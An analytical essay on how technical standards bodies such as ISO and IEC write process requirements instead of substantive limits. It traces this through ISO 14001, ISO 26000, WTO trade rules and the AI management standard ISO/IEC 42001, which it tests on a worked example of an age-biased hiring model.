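# Why technical standards bodies leave out substantive value commitments, and what that means for AI safety standards

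## What technical standards are and how they come to bind

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, methods or guidance for products, systems or organisations. Standards specify how a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, how software stores a photograph as a JPEG file and how a factory manages its waste. The best-known publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Compliance is usually voluntary, although many laws and commercial pressures make it less so.

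A substantive value commitment is a rule that fixes which outcomes are acceptable or whose interests a company must protect. For example, a standard for painted wooden toys makes such a commitment if it includes the sentence "the paint shall hold no more than this many milligrams of lead per kilogram". It doesn't if it requires only that "the manufacturer shall assess the risk of harm from lead in the paint", because a company could do the assessment and go on selling toys that poison children. Standards bodies have a reputation for agreeing on requirements to assess risk and leaving limits like the one on lead to somebody else. Whether they deserve that reputation, and why, now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because lawmakers are asking some of these bodies to work out in detail what the law requires of AI systems.

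### Four kinds of clause

The toy is enough to show the four kinds of clause that matter here.

| Kind of clause | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process requirement | A step that an organisation must carry out | "The manufacturer shall assess the risk that a child swallows paint." |
| Test method | How to measure a property | "Dissolve a paint sample in acid and measure the lead in the solution." |
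| Performance requirement | A measurable level that the product must reach | "The paint shall hold no more than this many milligrams of lead per kilogram." |
| Prohibition | Something that nobody may do or include | "The manufacturer shall not use lead-based paint." |

One document can contain all four, and a performance requirement is of little use without a test method, because nobody could check whether it was met. Some sentences are harder to classify. "The manufacturer shall set a limit for lead and keep to it" is a process requirement, even though it sounds like a performance requirement, because the manufacturer picks the number. Not every performance requirement expresses a value commitment. A tolerance on the width of a plug's pins, for example, is mostly there so that the plug fits the socket. Test methods are not quite neutral, because a method that measures lead only in the paint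 cannot support a limit on lead in the wood.

Management system standards, such as ISO 14001 on environmental management and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI, consist almost entirely of process requirements. They cover how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties, assesses risks and reviews itself.

Drafters in ISO and IEC write "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and they can put the same idea in either form. They are not allowed to write "the manufacturer shall obey the law". ISO keeps its voluntary documents separate from legislation and allows references to laws only for information.

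### Who sits and who votes

*Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) is a useful guide to the main standards bodies. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it for the Human Rights Council.

ISO and IEC each admit one member per country. Some of these national standards bodies are public agencies and others are private associations. Companies, universities and campaign groups have no national seat and normally work through their national body, which can nominate their people as experts or pass on their comments. Under the Directives, the procedural rules that ISO and IEC publish jointly (ISO/IEC, 2026), a national body chooses its status in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote and contribute. An observer receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Every national body may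 vote on the enquiry draft and the final draft, even if it has no status in the committee. In committees that ISO and IEC run jointly, each country has one vote. Experts write the drafts in working groups, where those appointed by P-members act in a personal capacity, not as national delegates.

The ITU is a specialised agency of the United Nations, and governments are its core members. Companies, universities and other organisations can join the study groups that write its standards, called recommendations, but OHCHR note that only states may vote. Membership costs most companies 31,800 Swiss francs a year for each of the two standards-writing sectors, on the 2023 fee scale. States may also object to a non-state organisation's admission, and few civil society groups appear on the membership lists. Some have taken part by joining a government's delegation instead, but this works only while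 the group and the government want the same things.

IEEE is a professional association of engineers. In some of its standards projects, individual engineers take part and vote in their own names, while in others companies and other organisations take part, with one vote each.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, not a standards body in the strict sense. Businesses, engineers, civil society groups and others develop its policies together, governments advise, and a board of directors makes the final decision. ICANN then uses contracts to bind the companies that run and sell domain names to those policies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, is looser still, in that anyone may take part and its standards are free to use.

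Participation is uneven even where standards processes are open. OHCHR describe participants in many of these processes as overwhelmingly corporate, with a strong tilt towards large companies from a handful of high- and middle-income countries. Such companies can pay people to follow hundreds of projects that each run for years. Most detailed drafting is in English, which excludes more people. Most bodies collect little systematic data on who takes part, but IETF data presented in 2021 showed 38.9 per cent of meeting participants in the United States and 9.7 per cent in China, and women made up 27 per cent of participants in the ITU's telecommunication study groups in 2022 and 2023. OHCHR have a mandate to promote human rights and drew heavily on submissions from interested parties. Their account of attitudes inside the committees relies more on testimony than their account of the membership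 rules, which is easy to check.

### How ISO and IEC approve a text

A proposal for a new standard needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members that vote. At least four of those in favour must promise experts, or five in a committee with 17 or more P-members. A working group then drafts the text, and the committee comments on successive versions until it reaches consensus. All national bodies can then vote in a 12-week enquiry ballot. An approved text can go straight to publication if the committee makes no further technical changes. Otherwise, the committee usually puts a final draft to another ballot, which lasts six weeks. These common rules apply from 5 October 2026, according to Rossi's (2026) letter to ISO's committees, *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Projects now have 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to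 a year for an international standard.

Both ballots use the same test. ISO/IEC approve a draft if

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour, and
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and other national bodies together, are against.

Abstentions do not count. Nor does a vote against that comes without any technical comment.

The last rule can change the result of a ballot. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against, and 15 other national bodies vote, 12 for and 3 against. The draft meets the first condition, with 70 per cent of P-members in favour, but fails the second, because 12 of the 45 votes, or 26.7 per cent, are negative. Now suppose that two of the nine P-members against gave no technical reasons. Their votes are not counted, so the negative share falls to 10 of 43, or 23.3 per cent, and the draft passes. If a national body sends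 comments that are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary has two weeks to raise this with it, and any disagreement goes to the technical management board, which oversees all the technical work. A country whose real objection is moral therefore has a reason to look for a technical one as well.

Consensus is separate from the ballot and belongs to the earlier committee stage. It means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, with no sustained opposition to substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It also requires a process that tries to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists and decides, case by case, which interests count as "concerned". Opposition counts as sustained only if it is recorded at a minuted meeting, maintained by an important part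 of those interests, and incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, since under the Directives sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The opponents can appeal. If the chair is in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle whether it goes forward.

So a single country cannot block an ISO or IEC standard by voting against it. A minority of a little over a quarter can.

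### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A standard's binding force comes from outside the standards body, most plainly from legislation. A legislature can name a standard in a statute and order companies to follow it, or it can set a general duty and treat conformity with the standard as evidence that a company has met that duty. According to OHCHR, states do both, and they order compliance particularly in matters of safety. The European Union bases much of its product law on the second method, which it calls "presumption of conformity". When a law relies on a standards body to specify what the legal requirements mean, OHCHR considers this effectively a delegation of regulatory functions. It argues that this raises questions of democratic legitimacy and that the state keeps its human rights obligations.

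Buyers can make a standard binding without a statute. A ministry that buys software or ambulances can write a standard into its tender, and a supplier that wants the order has to comply. Private buyers do the same in their contracts and can sue for breach if the supplier departs from the standard. Where products must work together, even a contract may be unnecessary, since a phone that does not follow the network's standard will not connect.

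Buyers and regulators then need a way to know who complies. Checking this is called conformity assessment. Its cheapest form is the supplier's declaration, in which the maker states in writing that its own product complies. The World Trade Organization's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017), a compilation from its committee on technical barriers to trade, lists what such declarations often need to be backed by: adequate market surveillance, substantial penalties for false statements, and suitable regulation and product liability law. The alternative is certification, in which an outside body audits the product or the organisation and issues a certificate. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, and agreements among accreditation bodies help certificates from one country gain acceptance in another. A certificate covers only what the standard requires,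 so if every clause is a process requirement, the auditor confirms only that the company carried out the process.

Finally, standards can come to bind through the courts. When an injured person sues for negligence, the judge must decide what a careful manufacturer would have done, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that. The evidence is rarely conclusive, since a company may follow the standard and still lose, or depart from it and show that its own method was as safe.

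### Trade law and the six principles

International standards also constrain governments. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) defines standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory. Under Article 2.4, a member state that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it. This duty also applies to an unfinished standard whose completion is imminent.

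A state may, however, set the standard aside where it would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. The legitimate objectives listed in Article 2.2 are national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of human health or safety, of animal or plant life or health, and of the environment. Fairness and human rights are not listed. A state can plead unlisted objectives, but Article 2.5 favours only regulations that serve listed ones. If such a regulation accords with the relevant international standard, other members must presume, until someone proves otherwise, that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. A state that departs from the standard in a way that may significantly affect trade must announce its draft early, notify the other members,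 and take their comments into account.

A government can fairly argue that the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets it depart from an international standard simply because the standard is too weak. The preamble recognises that countries may protect health, safety and the environment at the levels they consider appropriate. Annex 3, a code of good practice for standards bodies, names "an insufficient level of protection" as a ground for not using an international standard. Article 2.4 does not include those words, but the grounds it lists are only examples. Members can take a disagreement to WTO dispute settlement.

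The agreement covers products but not services, so it is less clear that it applies to an AI system that a company runs on its own servers and sells access to than to a machine that contains the same system. It also leaves out the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, which Article 1.4 places under a separate procurement agreement.

The TBT Agreement does not name the bodies whose standards count as international. In November 2000 the TBT Committee adopted six principles for developing such standards, which the WTO compilation reproduces in full:

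- Transparency: a body should announce new work early, make drafts available, and leave adequate time for written comments.
- Openness: membership should be open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage from proposal to vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process should not favour a particular supplier, country or region, and it should seek to reconcile conflicting arguments.
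- Effectiveness and relevance: standards should respond to regulatory and market needs without distorting competition or stifling innovation, and should not prefer one country's requirements where other countries' needs differ.
- Coherence: bodies should avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- Development dimension: bodies should look for tangible ways to help developing countries take part.

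All six principles concern how a body makes standards or how the standards affect trade. None sets a minimum level of protection. The fourth advises that standards should, whenever possible, be "performance based", and Article 2.8 of the WTO agreement applies the same preference to regulations. Under this approach, a rule specifies performance rather than design. It might state how well a toy's paint must resist chewing, for example, but leave the paint's formula to the maker. The drafters still have to decide how much resistance is enough.

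ISO and IEC place the six principles at the front of their Directives and present their procedures as the way to safeguard those principles. OHCHR reports that critics say the WTO's approach in effect recognises only ISO, IEC and the ITU as international standard-setters, and so leaves out most of the organisations that write standards for digital technology.

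## Environmental and social responsibility standards at ISO

ISO began in 1947 with standards for machinery, measurement and manufacturing. In the 1980s it moved into management with the ISO 9000 series on quality, and in September 1996 it published ISO 14001, on how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, followed in 2010 and covers human rights and labour practices as well. Standards on these subjects are hard to write without specifying which outcomes are acceptable. ISO 14001 nevertheless avoids doing so. ISO 26000 does specify acceptable outcomes, but it was deliberately written so that no organisation has to comply.

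### What ISO 14001 requires

ISO 14001 sets out a management system for a company's effects on the environment. The company writes a policy, assigns duties, sets objectives, trains staff, keeps records, audits and reviews the system, and then repeats the cycle. It chooses its own objectives, so a paper mill that plans to cut its discharges by 2 per cent can hold the same certificate as one that plans to cut them by half. ISO has since used the same management-system template for other subjects, including AI in ISO/IEC 42001.

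An outsider cannot tell from the certificate whether the company obeys environmental law, as *Managing a Better Environment* (Morrison, Cushing and colleagues, 2000) pointed out after a two-year study for the Pacific Institute, a Californian research group. The company must promise in its environmental policy to comply with the law, but it can be certified without actually complying.

The European Union had already adopted a more demanding model in 1993, the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), which industrial sites could join voluntarily. The original versions of the two compare as follows.

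| | ISO 14001 (1996) | EMAS (1993) |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The environmental policy | A regular environmental statement, with figures on emissions, waste and the use of energy, water and raw materials |
| Who checks | The company itself, or a private certifier that audits the system | An accredited verifier, who checks the system and validates the statement; a public body then registers the site |
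| Performance | Continual improvement of the management system, towards objectives that the company sets | Continuous improvement in performance, with the aim of matching the best technology that is economically viable |
| Environmental law | A commitment in the policy to comply | The public body must refuse or suspend a site if the enforcement authority reports a breach |

Like ISO 14001, EMAS set no emission limits of its own, so the biggest practical difference was what sites had to publish. EMAS required regular statements that let local residents track a site's emissions, while ISO 14001 required only that the site's environmental policy be public.

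Morrison and colleagues thought the most important weakness of ISO 14001 was its lack of meaningful public reporting. This put the standard behind some of industry's own codes, including the International Chamber of Commerce's charter and the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They objected to companies that advertised a certificate, or asked regulators for favourable treatment because of it, without publishing anything that would let others judge what it meant. They did not mind that the standard set no performance levels if a company used it only to improve its own management, and they thought its flexibility made it useful to organisations of any size in any country.

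Governments that wanted more than ISO 14001 required had to add it themselves. According to The ENDS Report's *How ISO 14001 dominated the global market*, the EU accepted ISO 14001 as the management-system part of EMAS. Companies still had to add the public statement and meet EMAS's other requirements. In pilot programmes, American agencies combined ISO 14001 with performance reporting, checks on legal compliance and a role for local communities.

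ISO has since revised the standard, most recently on 15 April 2026, but has not made it a performance standard. DNV, a company that certifies management systems, reports that one condition for the revision was to clarify existing requirements and limit new ones. ISO describes the standard's purpose as unchanged. The new edition incorporates a 2024 amendment that requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. An organisation can still comply if it concludes that climate change isn't relevant.

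### Who wanted it this way

The people most likely to ask for limits were underrepresented on the committee that wrote ISO 14001. Morrison and colleagues found too few members from Africa, Asia, and Eastern and Central Europe, and too few governments and campaign groups in the national bodies, including the American one. Krut and Gleckman, in their book *ISO 14001* (1998), describe a "democratic deficit" and say small firms also had trouble taking part.

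Multinational companies had no such trouble, and Clapp (1998), in *The Privatization of Global Environmental Governance*, found that industry supported the ISO 14000 series in the hope that it would pre-empt or at least soften state regulation. Chemical firms were especially open about this, according to The ENDS Report, and argued that companies with a voluntary management system should get lighter regulation. Clapp also argued that WTO recognition had in effect made the standards an international ceiling for environmental management systems.

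American companies had a further reason to dislike disclosure. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) points out that an outside audit can turn up violations, and that regulators may punish a company for violations it reports itself. Only about half the US states gave legal protection to companies that promptly disclosed and corrected the violations their audits found.

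This evidence concerns who took part and their motives, but it does not show which delegation struck out which clause. The lack of a set emissions level also has an innocent explanation, because ISO meant the standard for any organisation anywhere, and no single level would suit a bank, a farm and a steelworks. That does not explain why the standard requires no public report, since each organisation could publish its own figures.

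### Whether certification changes anything

By December 1999, about 13,370 organisations in 75 countries held an ISO 14001 certificate. The total now exceeds 670,000, according to the ISO survey figure in CSQA's *The new ISO 14001:2026 has been published*. The certificates' effect on the environment is harder to establish.

Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified companies obey the law better. They studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001, and measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that regulators listed each one as out of compliance. The averages were similar, at 11.4 per cent for certified facilities and 12.5 per cent for the others. But facilities choose whether to seek certification, and those with middling compliance records were more likely to do so than those that were always or never in compliance, so the averages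 could hide an improvement. Potoski and Prakash therefore modelled which facilities would join, using their past compliance, inspections, size, emissions and surroundings, and corrected for that choice when estimating the effect of certification. They estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by a little over 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

Most of that gain comes from the correction, so it depends on the model being right. One assumption was that a facility's past emissions affect its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. This is debatable, because a big polluter may simply have more equipment that can go wrong. Potoski and Prakash report that their result holds without this assumption, but the correction then depends on another one, about how unmeasured factors are distributed. The 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide,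 from roughly 1 to 14 points. Finally, officials decide which facilities are out of compliance, and all nine officials whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment to the environment. If inspectors gave certified facilities the benefit of the doubt, the records would improve without any change at the plant.

Even at face value, the result is better compliance with limits that the state had set. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if those limits were weaker.

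Better compliance does not necessarily mean less pollution, but Prakash and Potoski also concluded, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), that certified facilities pollute less on average. The Standards Council of Canada, Canada's ISO member, has since looked for an effect on greenhouse gases across 83 countries between 1999 and 2022. Its preliminary finding, in PR Newswire's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026), is that 1 per cent more certificates goes with 0.14 per cent less greenhouse gas per unit of GDP. If that relation held throughout, doubling the number of certificates would go with emissions intensity about 9 per cent lower. But this is a correlation, and a standards body announced it on the day the new edition went on sale. Countries that grow richer may gain certificates and shift from heavy industry to services at the same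 time. Emissions per unit of GDP can also fall while total emissions rise.

Comparable programmes have a mixed record. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of Responsible Care, which also relied on management systems, that found no improvement in members' emissions. Another study found that electric utilities in a US government climate programme cut carbon dioxide no more than utilities outside it. Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 does better because it requires outside audits, which the managers and regulators they interviewed often said discouraged shirking.

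Much therefore depends on the auditors. Morrison and colleagues found American certifiers uneven in their knowledge of environmental engineering and law, and inconsistent in what they audited. They also warned that suppliers whose big customers demanded certificates might build "paper" systems that satisfied an auditor without changing anything on the factory floor. National bodies, especially in poorer countries, would also be under pressure to make certification easier so that local firms could keep exporting.

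Process rules probably do some good where auditors are competent and a regulator already enforces limits. But the gain looks modest, and none of these studies shows that a management system can replace those limits.

### Why ISO 26000 became guidance

In 1996 a Swiss campaign group, Bread for All, suggested a series of social standards to ISO, which did not take up the idea. ISO's consumer committee reopened the subject a few years later. In 2003 ISO appointed an advisory group to decide whether a standard on corporate social responsibility was worth writing. Its members came from industry, trade unions, standards bodies, universities and campaign groups.

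In 2004 the group gave a qualified yes. It recommended guidance rather than a specification for assessing conformity. *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* (Ward, 2011) gives an inside account of what followed. Ward took part in the talks for an environmental research institute and warns that she is not neutral. She reports that many in industry feared campaigners would use a standard on corporate responsibility to hold companies to account. The group therefore dropped the word "corporate" and proposed a standard on the social responsibility of all kinds of organisations.

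This eased one worry but created another, because organisations of every kind include government departments and state-run companies. According to Reuters Events' *After nearly a decade of wrangling*, autocratic governments feared that activists would use the standard against them.

The advisory group also attached conditions. ISO had to recognise that it lacked the authority to set social obligations that properly belong to governments, and it had to avoid issues that only politics can resolve. ISO's technical management board accepted the conditions and concluded that "it is not feasible to harmonize substantive social responsibility commitments" (Diller 2012, *Private Standardization in Public International Lawmaking*). The board was openly choosing to leave out value commitments. The formal proposal added that the standard would use "should" rather than "shall" throughout and was not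 for third-party certification.

The working group still put a good deal of substance into the standard. It brought together about 450 experts in six groups: consumers, government, industry, labour, campaign groups and others. Diller contrasts ISO 26000, which sets objectives for results as well as for processes, with ISO 14001, which is neutral about results. ISO 26000 also includes a principle of respect for international norms of behaviour, meant as a reference point where national law gives too little social or environmental protection. But it contains no requirements, so an organisation can ignore all of it without being in breach of the standard.

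### The agreement with the International Labour Organization

ISO gave up more control over labour than over any other subject. In March 2005 it signed an agreement with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards. ISO promised that anything in ISO 26000 related to the ILO's subjects would be fully consistent with the ILO's standards, which would take priority in any conflict. If the ILO did not back a draft, ISO had to send the ILO's comments to every national body before the vote. The OECD and the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility initiative, later obtained similar agreements, but without the right to have their comments sent to national bodies before a vote.

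The ILO eventually concluded that the labour provisions did not appear to conflict with its standards. The international trade union confederation agreed, although it thought the process unsuitable for questions of public policy. The international employers' organisation withheld its support, citing confusion about the standard's purpose and experts who did not represent the groups they were supposed to speak for.

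The labour text is probably firm because others had already settled its substance. The working group did not have to negotiate a minimum age for employment, since ILO treaties already covered that. Diller, who was the ILO's deputy legal adviser but wrote in a personal capacity, thought ISO should defer to public bodies in this way more often, but she read the public policy principles ISO adopted in 2007 as discouraging further special arrangements.

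### The scope clause and the vote

Governments worried less about what ISO 26000 would ask of companies than about what others might do with it in a trade dispute or a court. The drafters therefore state in the scope clause that they do not intend the standard to serve as

- an "international standard", "guideline" or "recommendation" for the purposes of the agreement that established the WTO,
- a basis for presuming that a measure is consistent with WTO obligations,
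- a basis for legal actions, complaints, defences or other claims in any proceeding, or
- evidence of how customary international law, the law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, is evolving.

The first two points respond to the TBT Agreement, which favours national regulations that follow an international standard. Government experts from the United States and Canada led the demand for them at a meeting in Quebec in May 2009. If a European country restricted genetically modified products, for example, and based its rule on ISO 26000, it might claim that the rule was presumptively lawful. Chinese and Indian experts shared the concern and also feared that social responsibility would be used to justify new barriers to their exports. Austria and Sweden resisted because they thought the text might weaken the standard. They did not object to the standard becoming a basis for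 public policy, particularly in government purchasing. By the end of the meeting, it was clear that there would be no consensus without a trade clause. Ward doubts that the clause can guarantee anything, because ISO has no power to tell the WTO how to apply WTO rules.

The point about customary law arose because the positions government experts take in a meeting can count as evidence of what states accept. The US Trade Representative complained that an earlier draft contained "many mischaracterizations of international law". China disliked the principle of respect for international norms and proposed a principle of "respect for difference" that would override it. Ward thought this could have badly weakened the guidance. For instance, it could have undermined the advice to consult everyone a decision affects, since the custom in many places is to consult only people with power. The working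 group settled on a sentence advising organisations to consider political, cultural and legal diversity "while being consistent with international norms of behaviour".

The draft had narrowly passed its previous ballot, whose result came in February 2010. Of 78 votes, 18 were against, including those of China, India, Russia and nearly all the Arab states that voted. Two more votes against would have forced another round. The drafters then changed a disputed provision on discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, and the Arab bloc and China switched to voting yes. Ward thinks the sentence on diversity may have been critical for China.

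In the final ballot in September 2010, 66 countries voted for ISO 26000 and 5 against, with 11 abstentions, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Social Responsibility Standard* (2010). The United States, India, Cuba, Turkey and Luxembourg voted against it, though the United States and Luxembourg had supported the previous draft.

Some people still wanted certification, and the employers' organisation reported that Denmark's standards body was preparing a national standard, based on ISO 26000, to which companies could certify. Within weeks of ISO 26000's publication, the International Accreditation Forum, whose members accredit certifiers, resolved that there would be no accredited certification to ISO 26000 itself. When national bodies reviewed the standard in 2014, 20 of the 29 whose votes counted chose to keep it as it was, eight wanted to revise it, and none wanted to withdraw it, according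 to 26k-estimation, a website that follows the standard.

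## The ISO/IEC management standard for artificial intelligence

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which is part of JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. JTC 1 decided in 2017 to create SC 42, which first met in April 2018. The American member of ISO runs its secretariat, and Wael William Diab of the United States chairs it. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the organisations in liaison with SC 42, a status that lets them contribute but not vote. The European Parliament and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, take part only at the working-group level.

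SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the same text under the same title. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can use ISO/IEC 42001. The standard follows the management-system template of ISO 14001, so organisations can seek certification to it.

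### What the standard requires

An organisation starts by identifying its role with respect to AI, the purpose of its AI systems, the outside conditions that matter, and the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators. It then decides which of those requirements its management system will address and sets the management system's boundaries. Anyone who relies on a certificate should check those boundaries, because a bank might get certification for the department that runs its chatbot but not the one that scores loan applications.

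Top management then writes an AI policy. It must include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements" and another to keep improving the management system.

In the risk assessment, which comes next, the organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, identifies the risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, and estimates how each could affect the organisation, individuals and societies. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat. A designated manager must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

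So the organisation itself sets the acceptable level of risk, first when it writes the criteria and again when the manager signs. Under the standard's guidance, the AI policy should reflect business strategy and "the amount of risk the organization is willing to pursue or retain". NIST, the US government's standards institute, reads these clauses the same way. In a table matching its own AI risk framework to a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, it pairs "the organization's risk tolerance" with the clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment.

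In a separate impact assessment, the organisation must determine what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, both in their intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It must document the result and "consider" it in the risk assessment. It does not have to publish the result, but it can share it with interested parties of its choosing.

The organisation treats its risks by choosing controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38 controls in nine groups. They include a channel for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, criteria for testing a system before release, and a way for outsiders to report harm. None sets a level of accuracy, fairness or safety. The closest thing to a fixed minimum is the control on event logs, which an organisation must keep at least while a system is in use.

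Even that control is optional. The organisation lists the controls it considers necessary in a "statement of applicability" and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify leaving a control out on the grounds that it found no need for the control in its risk assessment and no outside rule requires it. It may also design its own controls.

The last steps are audit and improvement. Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own rules, and top management reviews the results. If someone finds that a requirement hasn't been met, the organisation must correct the failure, deal with the consequences and consider whether to remove the cause. The organisation must also keep improving the "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of the management system, which it can do every year without changing the AI.

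### A hiring model with a known fault

Suppose a software company sells employers a model that sorts job applications. The company tests it on 500 qualified applicants, of whom 400 are under 50 and 100 are 50 or older. The model wrongly rejects 40 of the younger applicants (10 per cent) and 30 of the older ones (30 per cent), for an overall rate of 14 per cent. The company knows these results and would rather not retrain the model.

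| Clause | What the company must do | How it can comply with the model unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2, AI policy | Commit to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system | Write both commitments into the policy |
| 6.1.1, risk criteria | Separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Accept any model that rejects no more than 15 per cent of qualified applicants overall |
| 6.1.2, risk assessment | Analyse the consequences, including those for individuals, and compare the result with the criteria | Record the 30 per cent rate and note that the overall rate is within the limit |
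| 6.1.4, impact assessment | Determine and document the effects on individuals and groups | Write down that older applicants will lose interviews they deserve |
| 6.1.3, risk treatment | Choose controls, justify exclusions, and have a manager accept the remaining risk | Tell employers about the higher error rate and have a manager sign |
| 9.2, internal audit | Check the management system against the standard and the company's own rules | Confirm that staff followed each step |
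| 10.2, corrective action | Correct any unmet requirement | Find nothing to correct, because the model meets the company's limit |

The company could therefore earn a certificate without changing the error rate, provided no law or contract forbids this. Telling the employers is a legitimate treatment, since the guidance gives almost exactly this example, saying that a supplier may tell its customer about a risk so that the customer can deal with it.

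Other parts of the guidance come closer to a substantive commitment. A company should consider how bias affects fairness, and adjust its data and model until fairness is "acceptable for the use case". If a model fails the company's own test criteria, the company should reconsider the model's intended use or manage the shortfall. But the company decides what is acceptable, and these are recommendations that it can skip without recording or explaining its decision.

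An auditor could still refuse the certificate if the company had left the older applicants out of the impact assessment, if no manager had accepted the risk, or if the company had promised to keep the rejection rate below 15 per cent in every age group and then did nothing about the breach. This gives companies an awkward incentive to set themselves loose limits, because a company with a strict limit is easier to fail.

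The law is a more serious obstacle. Many countries prohibit age discrimination in hiring, and the standard's definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "obligatory". An auditor could argue that a clear breach of discrimination law is an unmet requirement, which the company must correct. In practice, though, the auditor's job is to examine a management system, and only a court may be able to settle whether a gap between 10 and 30 per cent is unlawful. Where no law covers the gap, the auditor has no basis for requiring a correction.

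The exercise still has some value, because without it the company might never have recorded the 30 per cent rate or who decided to accept it. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use that record against the company. Knowing this, some managers would fix the model, but others might choose not to test it by age.

### Whether the companion standards add a limit

SC 42 has also worked on testing standards, which are an obvious place for a pass mark. ISO/IEC 42001 gives an example of how the committee expects companies to use such standards. An organisation decides that the F1 score suits its system, measures it as described in ISO/IEC TS 4213, an SC 42 document on classification performance, and then itself chooses the value the system should reach.

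The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. It falls when a model accepts people it should reject and also when it rejects people it should accept:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the hiring model, TP is the number of qualified applicants accepted, FP the number of unqualified applicants accepted, and FN the number of qualified applicants rejected. Suppose the model also accepts 50 unqualified applicants, 40 of them under 50 and 10 of them older. Then its F1 score is 860/980, or 0.88 overall, with 0.90 for the younger group and 0.78 for the older one. The model passes if the company requires 0.85 overall but fails if the company requires 0.85 for each group. The formula doesn't determine which requirement the company should use, so the company's choice decides whether the lower score for older applicants counts against the model.

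ISO/IEC 42001 also refers readers to documents on bias, data quality and the robustness of neural networks, but only for methods or further information. The only outside document whose contents can count as requirements is ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI vocabulary. A company could therefore be certified without meeting any pass mark that a testing document might contain.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers impact assessments in more detail, including when to carry one out, who should be responsible, which people to consider, and how to record benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. It includes a taxonomy of harms and a template. The standard would probably help the hiring company write a better assessment, and might make the company less likely to overlook older applicants by accident.

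*ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, which is entirely guidance, has a clause titled "Establishing thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and impact scales". According to the law firm CMS, organisations should set their own criteria for identifying such uses, along with procedures for escalating and approving them. A project that crosses a threshold therefore goes to more senior people, who may approve it.

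ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), is stricter, but its requirements apply to the certifiers. It addresses the kind of problem researchers had found among American ISO 14001 certifiers, whose knowledge of engineering and law was uneven. An auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI, and at least 24 hours of training in this kind of audit. The team as a whole must understand impact assessment, data quality and bias, and the legal obligations that apply to AI. Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management or carry out the clients' internal audits. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can count three audits of information security systems in place of three audits under ISO/IEC 42001.

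A client may also declare some information, such as source code or raw data, too sensitive to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. This decision matters a great deal for the hiring model, because an auditor who sees only summaries has to trust the company's account of its test results.

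The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer knows which document to ask for. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The software company may advertise that its management system is certified, but it may not put a mark on the hiring model. That would require a separate product certification scheme, to which the management certificate could contribute evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 makes the certificate more reliable evidence about management and rightly stops companies from presenting it as evidence about a product.

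### How rights become "applicable legal requirements"

ISO/IEC 42001 mentions "applicable legal requirements, including prohibited uses of AI" in a note on the outside conditions an organisation may need to take into account. The standard itself does not prohibit any use of AI. If a government bans a practice, the ban becomes part of the organisation's context, as does another government's decision to permit or even order the same practice.

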